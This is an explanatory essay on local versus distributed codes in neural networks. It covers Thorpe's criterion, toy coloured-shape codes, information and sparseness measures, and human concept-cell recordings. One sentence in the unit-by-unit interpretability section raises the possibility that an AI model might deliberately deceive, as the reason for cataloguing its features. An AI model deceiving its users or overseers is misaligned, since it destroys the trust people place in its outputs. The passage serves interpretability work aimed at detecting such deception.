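# Local and distributed coding in neural networks: Thorpe's criterion of the interpretable unit

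## What do "local" and "distributed" mean, and what did Thorpe's criterion add?

Local and distributed coding are two ways a network of neurons, real or artificial, can represent things. In a local code, a single element stands for a single thing, so one cell might stand for cups and another for keys. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity across many elements stands for each thing, and every element takes part in many patterns. The distinction comes from neuroscience and from connectionism, the branch of cognitive science that models the mind with networks of simple neuron-like elements. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems now use it too.

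The older way to distinguish local from distributed codes is to count how many elements represent each thing and how many things each element represents. In 1995, Simon Thorpe, a neuroscientist at the French research organisation CNRS, instead based the distinction on whether one can tell what a single element's activity means without looking at the rest of the network. The two methods classify many codes the same way, which is probably why people have so often treated them as the same method.

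### Units, codes and axes

A *unit* is one element of a network that takes an activity value: the firing rate of a biological neuron, say, or the number that an artificial neuron computes. A *code* is the rule that assigns a pattern of unit activity to each thing the network represents, and the list of those things is the *entity set*. Take an entity set of six objects, which the network meets one at a time, and units that are either active (1) or silent (0). Either of these codes would do the job:

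| Object | Code with six units | Code with four units |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| key | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| shoe | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 |
| lamp | 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| drum | 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| leaf | 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

Each string of digits is an *activation vector*, the list of all the units' activities at one moment. Bau's course notes, *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024), give the general version. The activities of a layer of $d$ units form a vector $\mathbf{h}$ in a $d$-dimensional space, and unit $i$ corresponds to the vector $e_i$, which has a 1 in place $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The vectors $e_i$ are the coordinate axes, at right angles to one another, and together they make up the *neuron basis*. Reading one unit means reading the activation vector along that unit's axis.

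An observer can, however, also read the code along directions other than the axes. In the four-unit code, adding the activities of units 1 and 2 gives 2 for the cup, 0 for the leaf and 1 for each of the other four objects. The direction $e_1 + e_2$ therefore picks out the cup, although no single unit does.

A unit is *selective* if it responds more to one category than to others, and how selective it is depends on the measure. This is a fairly weak property. A unit that averages 0.8 for dogs and 0.5 for other animals is selective for dogs, but nobody could conclude from a reading of 0.6 that a dog is in view. Researchers who study the internals of artificial networks, such as Olah (2023) in *Distributed Representations*, also use two stronger terms. A *monosemantic* unit responds to one recognisable concept, and a *polysemantic* unit responds to several unrelated ones. Every unit in the six-unit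 code is monosemantic, while unit 1 of the four-unit code is polysemantic because it is active for the cup, the key and the shoe.

### The counting definition

The standard reference for the older definition is a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, *Distributed Representations*. They define a local representation as one with a single computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps to represent many entities.

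For units that are either on or off, let $S_i$ be the set of entities for which unit $i$ is active. A code is local if every $S_i$ has exactly one member and no entity belongs to more than one $S_i$. It is distributed if each $S_i$ has several members and each entity belongs to several of the sets. In the four-unit code, $S_1$ = {cup, key, shoe} and $S_2$ = {cup, lamp, drum}. Every set has three members and every object belongs to two sets, so the code is distributed.

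Hinton and his co-authors cared about this because it affects learning. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If the patterns for gorillas and chimpanzees are similar, the changes in connection strength that store the new fact will also make the network more likely to conclude that gorillas like onions. If each animal has its own unit, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections doesn't change the gorilla unit's. To get the same generalization, the designer has to add another mechanism, commonly one that spreads activity from a unit to the units for similar concepts.

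But once activity spreads, the local network also has many units active for any one concept. Hinton and colleagues admitted that this made it hard for them to separate the two kinds of system cleanly. They thought the main remaining difference was that the local network has one unit that serves as a "handle". That unit is easy to name, and the theorist who built the network can more easily know what the parts stand for. This difference concerns what an observer can read from the network, and it comes close to the definition Thorpe gave nine years later. Hinton and colleagues gave it little weight, and warned that a theorist's sense of understanding such a network is often illusory if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

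They added that a brain or a large network has separate modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, and that the distributed patterns occur inside a module. They called this "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". However the two terms are defined, anyone who calls a code local or distributed therefore has to say which group of units they mean.

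### Thorpe's wording

Thorpe stated his criterion in "Localized versus distributed representations", his entry in *The Handbook of Brain Theory and Neural Networks* (1995). "With a local representation, activity in individual units can be interpreted directly", he wrote, whereas if the coding is distributed "individual units cannot be interpreted without knowing the state of other units" (p. 550, quoted in Roy 2012, *A theory of the brain*). Olah credits Thorpe's earlier paper, "Local vs. Distributed Coding" (*Intellectica* 8, 1989), with a set of example codes for coloured shapes that run from local to highly distributed.

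To apply the criterion, an observer looks at one unit with all the others hidden and tries to say what its activity means. With the six-unit code this is easy, because activity in unit 3 means the shoe. With the four-unit code, activity in unit 1 could mean the cup, the key or the shoe, which have nothing obvious in common. If the observer can also see unit 2 and it is active, the object is the cup, the only member that $S_1$ and $S_2$ share. If unit 2 is silent, the object is the key or the shoe, and the observer needs unit 3 as well. Unit 1's contribution therefore changes with the state of the other units, which is the dependence Thorpe described.

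Thorpe's procedure does not depend on the number of active units. His later chapter, *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, also separates that number from what can be learned from a single unit. In its abstract, he grants that a typical visual stimulus involves many millions of neurons across many regions of the visual cortex, but he leaves open how much an observer could learn about an individual object from the responses of a single neuron.

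### Equivalent, typical, or the only test?

Other authors have also linked distributed coding to single units that can't be interpreted alone, but they disagree about how close the link is. Tony Plate's encyclopedia entry, *Distributed representations* (2002), states the counting definition as two properties that he says researchers generally accept as sufficient for a distributed representation: more than one active neuron represents each concept, and each neuron helps represent more than one concept. He then calls Thorpe's criterion "another equivalent property". Roy quoted the passage in a comment on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Response to Plaut and McClelland in the story* (2012), where another commenter had complained that the definition of a distributed representation was too loose to disprove.

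Jeffrey Elman made a weaker claim in the same year as Thorpe's entry, while discussing a particular network. In *Language as a dynamical system*, Elman (1995) trained a network to predict the next word in sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". The input was a local code, with one unit per word, while training shaped the activities of the 70 hidden units. Elman wrote that distribution "typically has the consequence" that an observer gets no interpretable information from single hidden units, because the information more often lies along dimensions that run across several of them.

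Elman then looked for those dimensions with principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Position along the second component showed whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. An axis combining the first and third components separated verbs by whether a direct object was required, optional or excluded. A person could therefore read this information from these directions, though not from individual units. By writing "typically", Elman allowed for distributed codes whose individual units can be interpreted, which Plate's "equivalent" rules out.

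Roy, who argued that local representation is widespread in the brain, went furthest of the three. He dropped the counts from the definition altogether, and his only test of a local cell was whether it has "meaning and interpretation" on its own.

Researchers had not agreed on the terms before Thorpe. In his Pittsburgh dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), the philosopher Tim van Gelder complained that researchers claimed to find distributed representations in many places and characterised them in as many ways. He proposed that a representation is distributed if the same space represents several contents at once. He called this superposition, a word that people who study artificial networks now use more narrowly, for the storage of more features than there are units. In a later commentary, *Local versus distributed* (2005), Michael Spratling judged the two words a poor description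 of coding strategies and suggested that a better taxonomy might settle some of the arguments.

### Ten units for red

Counting the units and applying Thorpe's criterion can give different results. Suppose ten units all become active when something red is in view and stay silent otherwise. Any one of them signals red without the other nine, so the code is local by Thorpe's criterion, even though it uses ten units.

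If ten identical units each represent only red, the code is not local by the counting definition, which requires one unit per entity. It is not distributed either, because each unit helps to represent only one entity. In set notation, $S_1$ to $S_{10}$ are all {red}. Each set has one member, as in a local code, but red belongs to ten sets, as it might in a distributed one. The definition's two counts, units per entity and entities per unit, are usually both one or both more than one, but with identical copies only the first is more than one.

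The case is plausible because neurons die and fire noisily, so a brain with exactly one cell for each familiar person could lose its representation of someone if a single cell failed. Critics of the grandmother cell (a neuron that stands for one specific familiar person or object) had asked whether the theory requires exactly one such cell for each. Roy replied that local representation makes no claim about redundancy, and that neither did Jeffrey Bowers, the psychologist who had revived the grandmother cell in 2009.

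The ten red units do not fit Bowers's description of a distributed code, because each is devoted to red and none contributes to several different representations, as Bowers required. The wording of one passage, quoted in LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, might mislead a quick reader. It describes distributed codes as having "no one unit devoted to coding a given word, object, or person", which could seem to cover the red units because no *one* of them is the only unit coding red.

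The ten copies show that using many units per entity is not enough to make a code distributed. They do not refute Plate, because he requires both of his properties and the copies have only the first. He and Thorpe can therefore agree that the code is not distributed. Plate's equivalence does fail for a code with one unit for "red" and another for "square". Two active units represent a red square, and the red unit also helps to represent a red circle, so both of Plate's properties hold. Yet an observer can interpret the red unit without looking at the square unit.

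### Reading a network one unit at a time

This distinction matters to anyone who inspects a network unit by unit. The usual procedure is to show the network many inputs, note which ones activate a unit most strongly, label the unit, and move on to the next. If the code is local in Thorpe's sense, the labels form a catalogue of what those units represent. According to Bau, a team at the AI company Anthropic wanted such a catalogue because they hoped to list every feature in a model and so gain some confidence that it would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. A list of the neurons would be enough if each feature had its own neuron, but if each neuron helps to encode several features, the investigator doesn't know where to look for them, or even what they are.

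The catalogue can also be wrong without anyone noticing. An observer who tests the four-unit code with only the cup, the lamp, the drum and the leaf will find unit 1 active for the cup alone and reasonably label it the cup unit, but unit 1 is also active for the key. Counting active units would not have revealed the mistake. The red code has ten units active at once, and all of their labels are correct. The four-unit code has only two active for any object, yet labelling any of its units with a single object would be wrong.

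## How does the criterion sort four codes for the same coloured shapes?

The cup, the key and the shoe in the earlier four-unit code had nothing obvious in common, so a unit that was active for all three was almost bound to be hard to interpret. Thorpe's own example, from 1989, uses stimuli that share attributes. It combines four shapes with four colours to make sixteen stimuli, and every unit is either active or silent. Olah borrows the example and gives Thorpe's names for four ways of coding the stimuli: local, semi-local, semi-distributed and high-distributed.

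Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that there are two different ways to make the local code "more distributed", although the codes' names suggest a single scale. One way is to give colour and shape separate units, and the other is to represent more items than there are units. Olah later called these composition and superposition. An observer can apply Thorpe's criterion without settling how many scales there are, by working out from one active unit which of the sixteen stimuli could be in view.

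In the versions below, the colours are red, green, blue and black, and the shapes are circle, square, triangle and cross. One stimulus appears at a time, all sixteen combinations are equally likely, and the observer already knows which stimuli activate the unit. That last assumption makes the observer's task much easier, since finding this out is most of the work in a real network.

### The local code: a unit for each coloured shape

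The local code has sixteen units, one for each combination of colour and shape.

| Unit | Active for |
|---|---|
| 1 | red circle |
| 2 | red square |
| 3 | red triangle |
| ... | ... |
| 16 | black cross |

If unit 3 is active, the stimulus is the red triangle. Only one of the sixteen candidates remains and the observer doesn't need any other unit, so the code is local by Thorpe's criterion, as it is by counting.

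A silent unit is much less informative. If unit 3 is silent, fifteen candidates remain, and three of them are red. Even in a code this local, no single unit stands for red, so an observer who wants to know whether the stimulus is red has to check four units. Olah notes that a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the units' activities) could certainly predict "red" from this code, but he still doesn't think the code has a "red" feature.

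### The semi-local code: separate units for colour and shape

The semi-local code has eight units, four for the colours and four for the shapes. Each stimulus activates one of each.

| Stimulus | Red | Green | Blue | Black | Circle | Square | Triangle | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red triangle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| red square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| blue square | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

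When the red unit is active, the shape could be the red circle, square, triangle or cross. All four are red, so the observer can name the colour without looking at another unit. The code is therefore local by Thorpe's criterion, relative to colours and shapes.

With the sixteen coloured shapes as entities, the code with separate colour and shape units is distributed by the counting definition of Hinton and colleagues, because two units represent each object and each unit helps represent four objects. This is why Plate's equivalence failed on such a code. But the counts depend on the entity set. If the entities are the four colours, each colour has one unit that represents only that colour, so the colour units are also local by the counting definition.

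The result of Thorpe's criterion depends on the entity set in the same way. If the observer has to name the object and not just its colour, the red unit alone leaves four possible objects, and the observer needs the shape units to choose among them. The code is therefore distributed relative to objects. For this code, the two definitions give the same answer if both use the same list of entities. They seem to conflict because someone who counts will naturally count objects, while someone who looks at one unit will accept whatever label fits it.

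Stewart and colleagues reached a related conclusion from networks of simulated spiking neurons. They argued that calling neurons localist or distributed makes sense only for a specified set of stimuli, because the same neurons can seem to be either depending on the inputs considered.

### The semi-distributed code: two units to find a colour

In the semi-distributed code, colour and shape still have separate groups of units, but different colours share units within one group, and different shapes share units within the other. Olah gives two of the pairings, in which A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. The table below extends those pairings into an illustration with three units for colour and three for shape.

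| Colour | A | B | C | | Shape | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 1 | 1 | 0 | | square | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red | 1 | 0 | 1 | | circle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | | triangle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| black | 0 | 0 | 0 | | cross | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A green square activates A, B, D and E. A red triangle activates A, C, E and F, and a black cross activates nothing.

Suppose the observer sees only that A is active. This rules out blue and black, but the stimulus could still be green or red and have any of the four shapes, so eight candidates remain. A unit like this is partly interpretable because it narrows down one attribute without settling it. Olah says that such units "begin to have some meaning", although they are polysemantic.

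Reading a second unit identifies the colour. A and B are both active for green, only A for red, only B for blue, and neither for black. Sums can also identify a colour, as they did the cup in the earlier four-unit code. A + B reaches 2 only for green, A + C only for red, and B + C only for blue. Olah therefore prefers to treat such sums, or directions, as carrying the meaning.

This code is distributed relative to colours under a strict reading of Thorpe's wording, because nobody can name the colour from A alone. Thorpe's "semi-" allows for degrees. Page, a psychologist who defends localist models, wants a definition that makes "semi-distributed" and "semi-localist" as meaningless as "semi-pregnant". He also says that his commitment to localist models required localist representations of certain entities or classes of entity, but did not require him to reject distributed representation as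 such.

A yes-or-no answer works well for the semi-local code, which an observer can call localist for colours and distributed for coloured shapes, without needing the term "semi-local". It works less well for unit A, which is not a unit for any one stimulus, colour or shape. A yes-or-no answer would put A in the same class as a unit whose stimuli have no attribute in common. But an observer who sees A active knows something about the colour, and it seems useful to have a way of saying so.

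### The high-distributed code: four units for everything

Four on-off units have $2^4 = 16$ possible patterns, exactly enough for the sixteen stimuli. This is the code that Thorpe called high-distributed and that others call dense. Here is one possible assignment, again an illustration, with the states of units 1 to 4 in order:

| | Circle | Square | Triangle | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0000 | 0111 | 1001 | 1110 |
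| Green | 0101 | 0010 | 1100 | 1011 |
| Blue | 1010 | 1101 | 0011 | 0100 |
| Black | 1111 | 1000 | 0110 | 0001 |

If unit 1 is active, the stimulus is one of eight: the red triangle or cross, the green triangle or cross, the blue circle or square, or the black circle or square. These eight include two of every colour and two of every shape. Each colour and each shape therefore still has a probability of one in four, as it did before the observer looked at the unit. The observer has ruled out half of the stimuli but learned nothing about colour alone or shape alone.

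Looking at a second unit doesn't help much with either attribute. If unit 2 is active too, the candidates are the red cross, the green triangle, the blue square and the black circle, which still include every colour and every shape. If unit 3 is also active, the red cross and the black circle remain. Only unit 4 distinguishes them, so after reading three of the four units the observer is still unsure of both the colour and the shape.

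The small number of units in the high-distributed code doesn't explain why they are hard to interpret. In the semi-distributed code, any two of the three colour units identify the colour, and any two of the three shape units identify the shape, so C and F can be removed. The trimmed code then has four units and uses all sixteen patterns, just like the high-distributed code, and every unit is active for eight stimuli. Yet unit A still means "green or red", while unit 1 in the high-distributed code has no comparable description.

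The two four-unit codes have the same numbers of units, active units and stimuli per unit, and swapping patterns among the stimuli turns one code into the other. They differ in which eight stimuli share a unit, and in whether those eight have something in common that an observer would recognise. How much this difference matters depends on which sets of stimuli one accepts as concepts, and "green or red" is a slightly awkward case.

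### How much information does one unit carry?

Information theory gives a measure of how much a unit narrows down the stimulus. One bit is the amount that cuts the number of equally likely candidates in half. Suppose a unit is active for $k$ of $n$ equally likely stimuli. An observer who sees it active goes from $n$ candidates to $k$ and gains $\log_2(n/k)$ bits. An observer who sees it silent goes from $n$ to $n-k$ and gains $\log_2(n/(n-k))$ bits. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is

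$$I = \frac{k}{n}\log_2\frac{n}{k} + \frac{n-k}{n}\log_2\frac{n}{n-k}.$$

For a local unit, $k = 1$ and $n = 16$. The unit gives 4 bits when it is active, which happens one time in sixteen. The other fifteen times it gives about 0.09 bits. The average is $\frac{1}{16} \times 4 + \frac{15}{16} \times 0.09$, or about 0.34 bits.

The last column below gives the average information about colour alone. It uses a colour unit for the semi-local and semi-distributed codes, since their shape units give no information about colour.

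| Unit from | Active for | Bits when active | Bits when silent | Average bits | Average bits about colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| local code | 1 of 16 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| semi-local code | 4 of 16 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| semi-distributed code | 8 of 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| high-distributed code | 8 of 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average information from a unit goes up as the bits from its active state go down. This follows from the formula, which gives the highest average when a unit is active for half of the stimuli, leaving eight candidates whether it is active or inactive. The local unit has the lowest average of the four but is the easiest to interpret, so a unit that carries more information on average can be harder to interpret.

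The gap grows with the number of stimuli. In a local code for 1,000 stimuli, an active unit gives about 10 bits, but the average falls to roughly 0.01 bits because the unit is almost always inactive. A unit that is active for half of the 1,000 stimuli still averages 1 bit, but leaves 500 possible stimuli.

The amount of information a unit carries does not determine how easy it is to interpret. Units in the semi-distributed and high-distributed codes all carry 1 bit on average and 1 bit when active, and differ only in what that bit is about. A's bit is entirely about colour, while unit 1's bit gives no information about colour or shape unless it is combined with the other units. The number of bits measures how far a unit narrows the list of possible stimuli, but to label the unit, an observer also needs to know whether the remaining stimuli belong together.

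Adding up the averages shows how much the units overlap. Four bits are enough to identify one stimulus of sixteen. The averages sum to about 5.4 bits for the sixteen local units, about 6.5 for the eight semi-local units, and 6 for the six semi-distributed units, so in each of these codes some of what one unit conveys is already available from others. The four high-distributed units sum to exactly 4. Elhage and colleagues describe this extreme as a code that uses the population's full capacity, where every neuron is needed to represent every input. The observer in the example above therefore had to read all four units to identify the red cross.

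An average alone isn't enough to identify the kind of code that produced it. Rolls, Treves and Tovee, who studied neurons in the temporal visual cortex, measured 0.33 bits with one neuron and 2.77 bits with 14. The first figure is close to the local unit's 0.34 only because the toy example happens to have sixteen stimuli. A neuron that responds noisily, and in different degrees, to many stimuli could easily have the same average. The growth of the total as one adds neurons is better evidence. In a local code, as Rolls and colleagues note, the number of stimuli encoded increases only linearly with the number of cells, whereas each extra unit in the high-distributed code doubles it.

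The codes differ in the same way if the designer adds a fifth colour, which makes twenty stimuli. The local code needs four new units, one for each shape in the new colour. The semi-local code needs one. The high-distributed code also needs one, because its four units have no patterns left. The fifth unit raises the number of patterns to 32, which leaves twelve for further stimuli. A semi-local code therefore needs far fewer units than a local one when there are many combinations, and an observer can still label each unit. This works only because the stimuli share attributes, and a set of twenty unrelated objects would have no shared colours or shapes for the units to represent.

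### Two objects at once

All these readings assume that only one stimulus is in view. Elhage and colleagues stress that a maximally dense code makes most sense if items never occur together, because a network that represents one item at a time can share units heavily between items. Suppose two objects appear, and a unit is active whenever either object would have activated it alone.

The local code copes without trouble. A red circle and a blue square activate two units, and both labels are correct.

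In the semi-local code, a red triangle and a blue square activate the units for red, blue, triangle and square. A blue triangle and a red square would activate the same four, so the code represents the right attributes but not which colour goes with which shape. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. Each unit's label is still correct. For example, the red unit is active when something red is in view.

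The semi-distributed code does worse. Red activates A and C, and blue activates B and C, so a red object next to a blue one activates all three colour units. An observer who reads A and B as a pair will then report green when nothing green is there. The mistake comes from combining the two units, since the weaker reading of A alone, that something green or red is in view, is still true.

In the high-distributed code, units are informative only in combination. A green triangle has the pattern 1100 and a green square has 0010. Together they produce 1110, which is also the pattern for a red cross.

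## How does a unit that can be interpreted differ from a sparse code?

On average, a stimulus activates half of the units in the high-distributed code, so two objects seen together can easily produce the pattern for a third. This happens less often when fewer units are active at once. A code is a *sparse code* if few units are active for any one input, or if each unit is active for few inputs. The opposite is a *dense code*. When a unit in a sparse code becomes active, an observer can narrow the input down to a few candidates. Sparseness still doesn't measure how interpretable a unit is, because interpretability depends on which inputs the unit responds to, and sparseness depends only on how many.

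### Measuring sparseness

Suppose a grid has one row per unit and one column per input, and each entry records whether the unit is active or silent for that input. *Population sparseness* is the share of units active for one input (a column). *Lifetime sparseness* is the share of inputs that activate one unit (a row). Over the whole grid, the two have the same average, because both averages equal the number of active entries divided by the total number of entries.

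The fraction of units that respond to a particular input can differ greatly from the fraction of inputs that activate a particular unit. If the same ten units out of 100 respond to every input and the other ninety never respond, each input activates only 10% of the population, but the ten active units carry no information about which input is present. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, warn of a milder form of this in monkey cortex, where correlated responses to different stimuli can mimic the statistics of a sparse code.

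Real neurons are not simply on or off, so neuroscientists often use a measure that Treves and Rolls devised for graded firing rates:

$$a = \frac{(\text{mean rate})^2}{\text{mean}(\text{rate}^2)}$$

For population sparseness, the means are over the units' responses to one input, while for lifetime sparseness they are over one unit's responses to all the inputs. A lower $a$ means a sparser code. If 10 of 100 units fire at 20 spikes per second and the rest are silent, the mean rate is 2, and its square is 4. The mean of the squared rates is $10 \times 400 / 100 = 40$, so $a = 4/40 = 0.1$, which equals the fraction of active units. If the 10 units all fired at some other rate, $a$ would still be 0.1, because the squared rate appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

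The measure is sensitive to background firing. If the other 90 units fire at 4 spikes per second instead of staying silent, $a$ rises from 0.1 to about 0.58, although the same ten units still stand out. Rolls's data in *Cortical coding* show the same effect. For 14 neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, the average lifetime value across 68 images was 0.65, but it fell to 0.33 when each neuron's spontaneous firing rate was subtracted. A neuron that responded to only one image would have scored 1/68, or about 0.015, and Rolls counts the gap as evidence against grandmother cells. He adds that at least ten times as many neurons responded to none of the images, so the true value must be much lower than 0.33.

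In *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, Magyar and Collins (2014) think the high values can be completely misleading. If a neuron fires weakly for many stimuli and very strongly for a few, $a$ may mostly reflect variation among the weak responses. They prefer to set a threshold and measure the share of stimuli that push the neuron's firing above it. In the example above, a threshold of 10 spikes per second brings the measured sparseness back to 0.1.

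Sparseness can be calculated from the responses alone, without knowing what the stimuli were. A unit active for seven pictures of one person therefore has the same lifetime sparseness as a unit active for seven unrelated pictures.

### Four combinations

A code can therefore be sparse or dense, with or without interpretable units. Below, $a$ is lifetime sparseness.

| | Single units can be interpreted | Single units cannot be interpreted |
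|---|---|---|
| **Sparse** | Sixteen units, one for each coloured shape ($a$ = 0.06) | A hippocampal cell that is active in unrelated places in two rooms ($a$ = 0.02) |
| **Dense** | Twenty units for yes-or-no attributes, each true of half the objects ($a$ = 0.5) | Four on-off units for sixteen coloured shapes ($a$ = 0.5) |

The hippocampal cell is a *place cell*, a neuron that fires when an animal is in a particular area, called the cell's place field. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, cite recordings from rodents in which the same neuron had completely separate place fields in two very similar environments. For the table, suppose each of two rooms has 50 distinguishable positions and the cell is active at one position in each. It is then active for 2 positions out of 100, which makes it sparser than a unit in the local code for coloured shapes. Yet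 an observer who sees only this cell fire can't tell whether the rat is by the door of one room or in the far corner of the other. The cell identifies the position only once other cells show which room the rat is in. The code for positions across both rooms is therefore distributed in Thorpe's sense, no matter how rarely the cell fires.

The attribute units, by contrast, can be interpreted but do not form a sparse code. Suppose they stand for properties such as "alive", "heavy" and "edible", and about half of the objects have each property. An average object then activates about ten of the twenty units, and each unit is active for about half of the objects. Many neuroscientists would call this code fully distributed, since half is the densest value on the usual scale. But activity in the "alive" unit still means that the object is alive, regardless of which other units are active.

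Sparseness limits how many entities an active unit could indicate, but it guarantees that the unit has a simple label only when the unit is active for a single entity in the set.

Plaut and McClelland, two psychologists who work with distributed models, drew a similar distinction in reply to Bowers's 2009 article on the grandmother cell. Bowers had listed dense coding (many active units, each responding to unrelated things), coarse coding (many units, each responding to similar things) and sparse coding (few units, each responding to unrelated things). Plaut and McClelland thought this list conflated two quantities that can vary separately. *Sparsity* is the fraction of neurons in a population that something activates, and *perplexity* is the degree to which the things a neuron responds to are unrelated. (Perplexity means something different in information theory.) They call a neuron that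 responds to several apparently unrelated things "multiplex", which is close to what researchers on artificial networks now call polysemantic.

They also equate an interpretable response with a low-perplexity one, so Thorpe's criterion belongs on the perplexity dimension. They define perplexity in words, without a formula. An experimenter can calculate sparsity from firing rates alone, but measuring perplexity requires judging which stimuli are related. This is probably part of why arguments about whether neurons are local have so often used sparsity figures.

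### Neurons that respond to Jennifer Aniston

The best-known test case comes from the human medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted to find where their seizures began. In a morning session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. Later, the researchers showed three to eight different views of each person or thing whose picture had produced a response.

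The recordings in the later sessions yielded 993 signals. Of these, 343 were attributed to single neurons, while each of the other 650 could have mixed several neurons. A picture counted as producing a response if the spike count exceeded the baseline mean by five standard deviations and there were at least two spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared. By this standard, 132 signals responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures.

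That figure is a lifetime sparseness. The researchers used the later views to test a different property, invariance. For each responsive signal, they measured how well a threshold on the spike count separated pictures of one person or thing from all the other pictures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. They called the signal invariant if its score for these pictures was higher than for 99 randomly chosen sets. Of the 132 signals, 51 passed, with a median score of 0.94.

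One neuron fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and for none of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs and a drawing of Halle Berry, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name, but not for other people dressed as Catwoman. A third signal, possibly from several neurons, responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House.

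These results are better evidence for interpretability than the 2.8% figure. A drawing, a photograph and a written name have few visual features in common, but all refer to Halle Berry. The signal for the two buildings followed what the patient thought the picture showed, even when the patient was wrong. Quian Quiroga's *Gnostic cells in the 21st century* uses the term *concept cells* for neurons in this region with very high specificity and invariance. Specificity roughly corresponds to sparseness, while invariance requires the pictures that activate the cell to have something in common.

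*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a neuron that was highly selective for a picture of Stonehenge, yet fired only 45% of its spikes in the session in response to it. The rest came during other pictures or between trials. An observer would therefore need a clear burst of spikes to tell that Stonehenge was on the screen, because a guess based on a single spike would be wrong more often than right.

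Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each such cell codes for only one thing. Eight of the 51 invariant signals responded to two different people or objects, and a session of about half an hour can test only a tiny part of what a person knows. Finding an effective picture so quickly also seemed suspicious, because a cell that responds to only one of the thousands of people and objects a patient knows should be very hard to find.

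### From a few responses to 50 or more objects

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), turned this suspicion into an estimate. They treated each neuron as either responding or not, and let $a$ be the probability that it responds to a randomly chosen stimulus. Before seeing the data, they gave every value of $a$ between 0 and 1 equal probability. If a neuron responds to $s$ of $S$ stimuli, Bayes' rule then gives the probability density

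$$f(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}a^s(1-a)^{S-s}.$$

The average of this distribution is $(s+1)/(S+2)$. It is about 2% for a neuron that responds to one of 100 pictures, and about 1% for a neuron that responds to none, mostly because 100 pictures are too few to distinguish a neuron that responds to one thing in 1,000 from one that responds to one in 100,000. Waydo and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from the neurons recorded together in each session, then averaged over 34 sessions with 1,425 signals from 11 patients.

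When a response had to exceed the baseline by five standard deviations, the averaged distribution peaked at 0.23% and had a mean of 0.54%. With a threshold of three, the peak was at 0.70% and the mean was 1.2%. They concluded that $a$ most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

To convert the percentage into a number of objects, they used an existing estimate that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 discrete objects. At 0.54%, each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The region has about a billion neurons, so a typical stimulus would activate some 5 million. The range of 50 to 150 reflects only the uncertainty about how many objects people recognise. Using the full range of 0.2% to 1% widens it to between 20 and 300.

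The multiplication also assumes that these neurons represent everything a person can recognise. Waydo and colleagues mention that the neurons might instead signal that something is familiar or recent. In that case, a neuron might respond to only one or a few of perhaps hundreds of stimuli that the memory system is tracking at the time.

Even if the estimate of 100 objects per neuron is right, it doesn't answer Thorpe's question, because it doesn't show how the objects are related. Roy lists two suggestive pairs from the same group's later recordings. One neuron fired for the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but not for other landmarks, and another fired for a spider and a snake but not for other animals. A neuron that responded to a hundred objects related in this way might have a usable label, but one that responded to Jennifer Aniston, a spanner and ninety-eight other unrelated things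 would not, even though its lifetime sparseness would be the same.

### Responding to something and coding for it

Bowers thought that these data were compatible with local coding. In a passage from his 2009 article that Plaut and McClelland quote, he wrote that the critical question is whether a neuron "codes for more than one thing", not whether it responds to more than one. This difference arises naturally in localist models. McClelland and Rumelhart's model of word recognition has one unit per word, and the letters of "blur" strongly activate the unit for "blur" but also partly activate the unit for "blue". In a retrospective blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers describes the hypothesis in similar terms: a neuron responds most strongly to one familiar category and less to similar ones, and the person identifies the category when the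 neuron's firing passes some threshold.

Bowers also suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli that one neuron responds to might all be of the same person. Plaut and McClelland showed that this is inconsistent with the estimate of $a$. Waydo and colleagues defined $a$ over distinct things, so a neuron that responds to exactly one of $U$ things has $a = 1/U$. With $a$ at its lowest likely value of 0.2%, $U$ would have to be 500, far fewer things than a person recognises.

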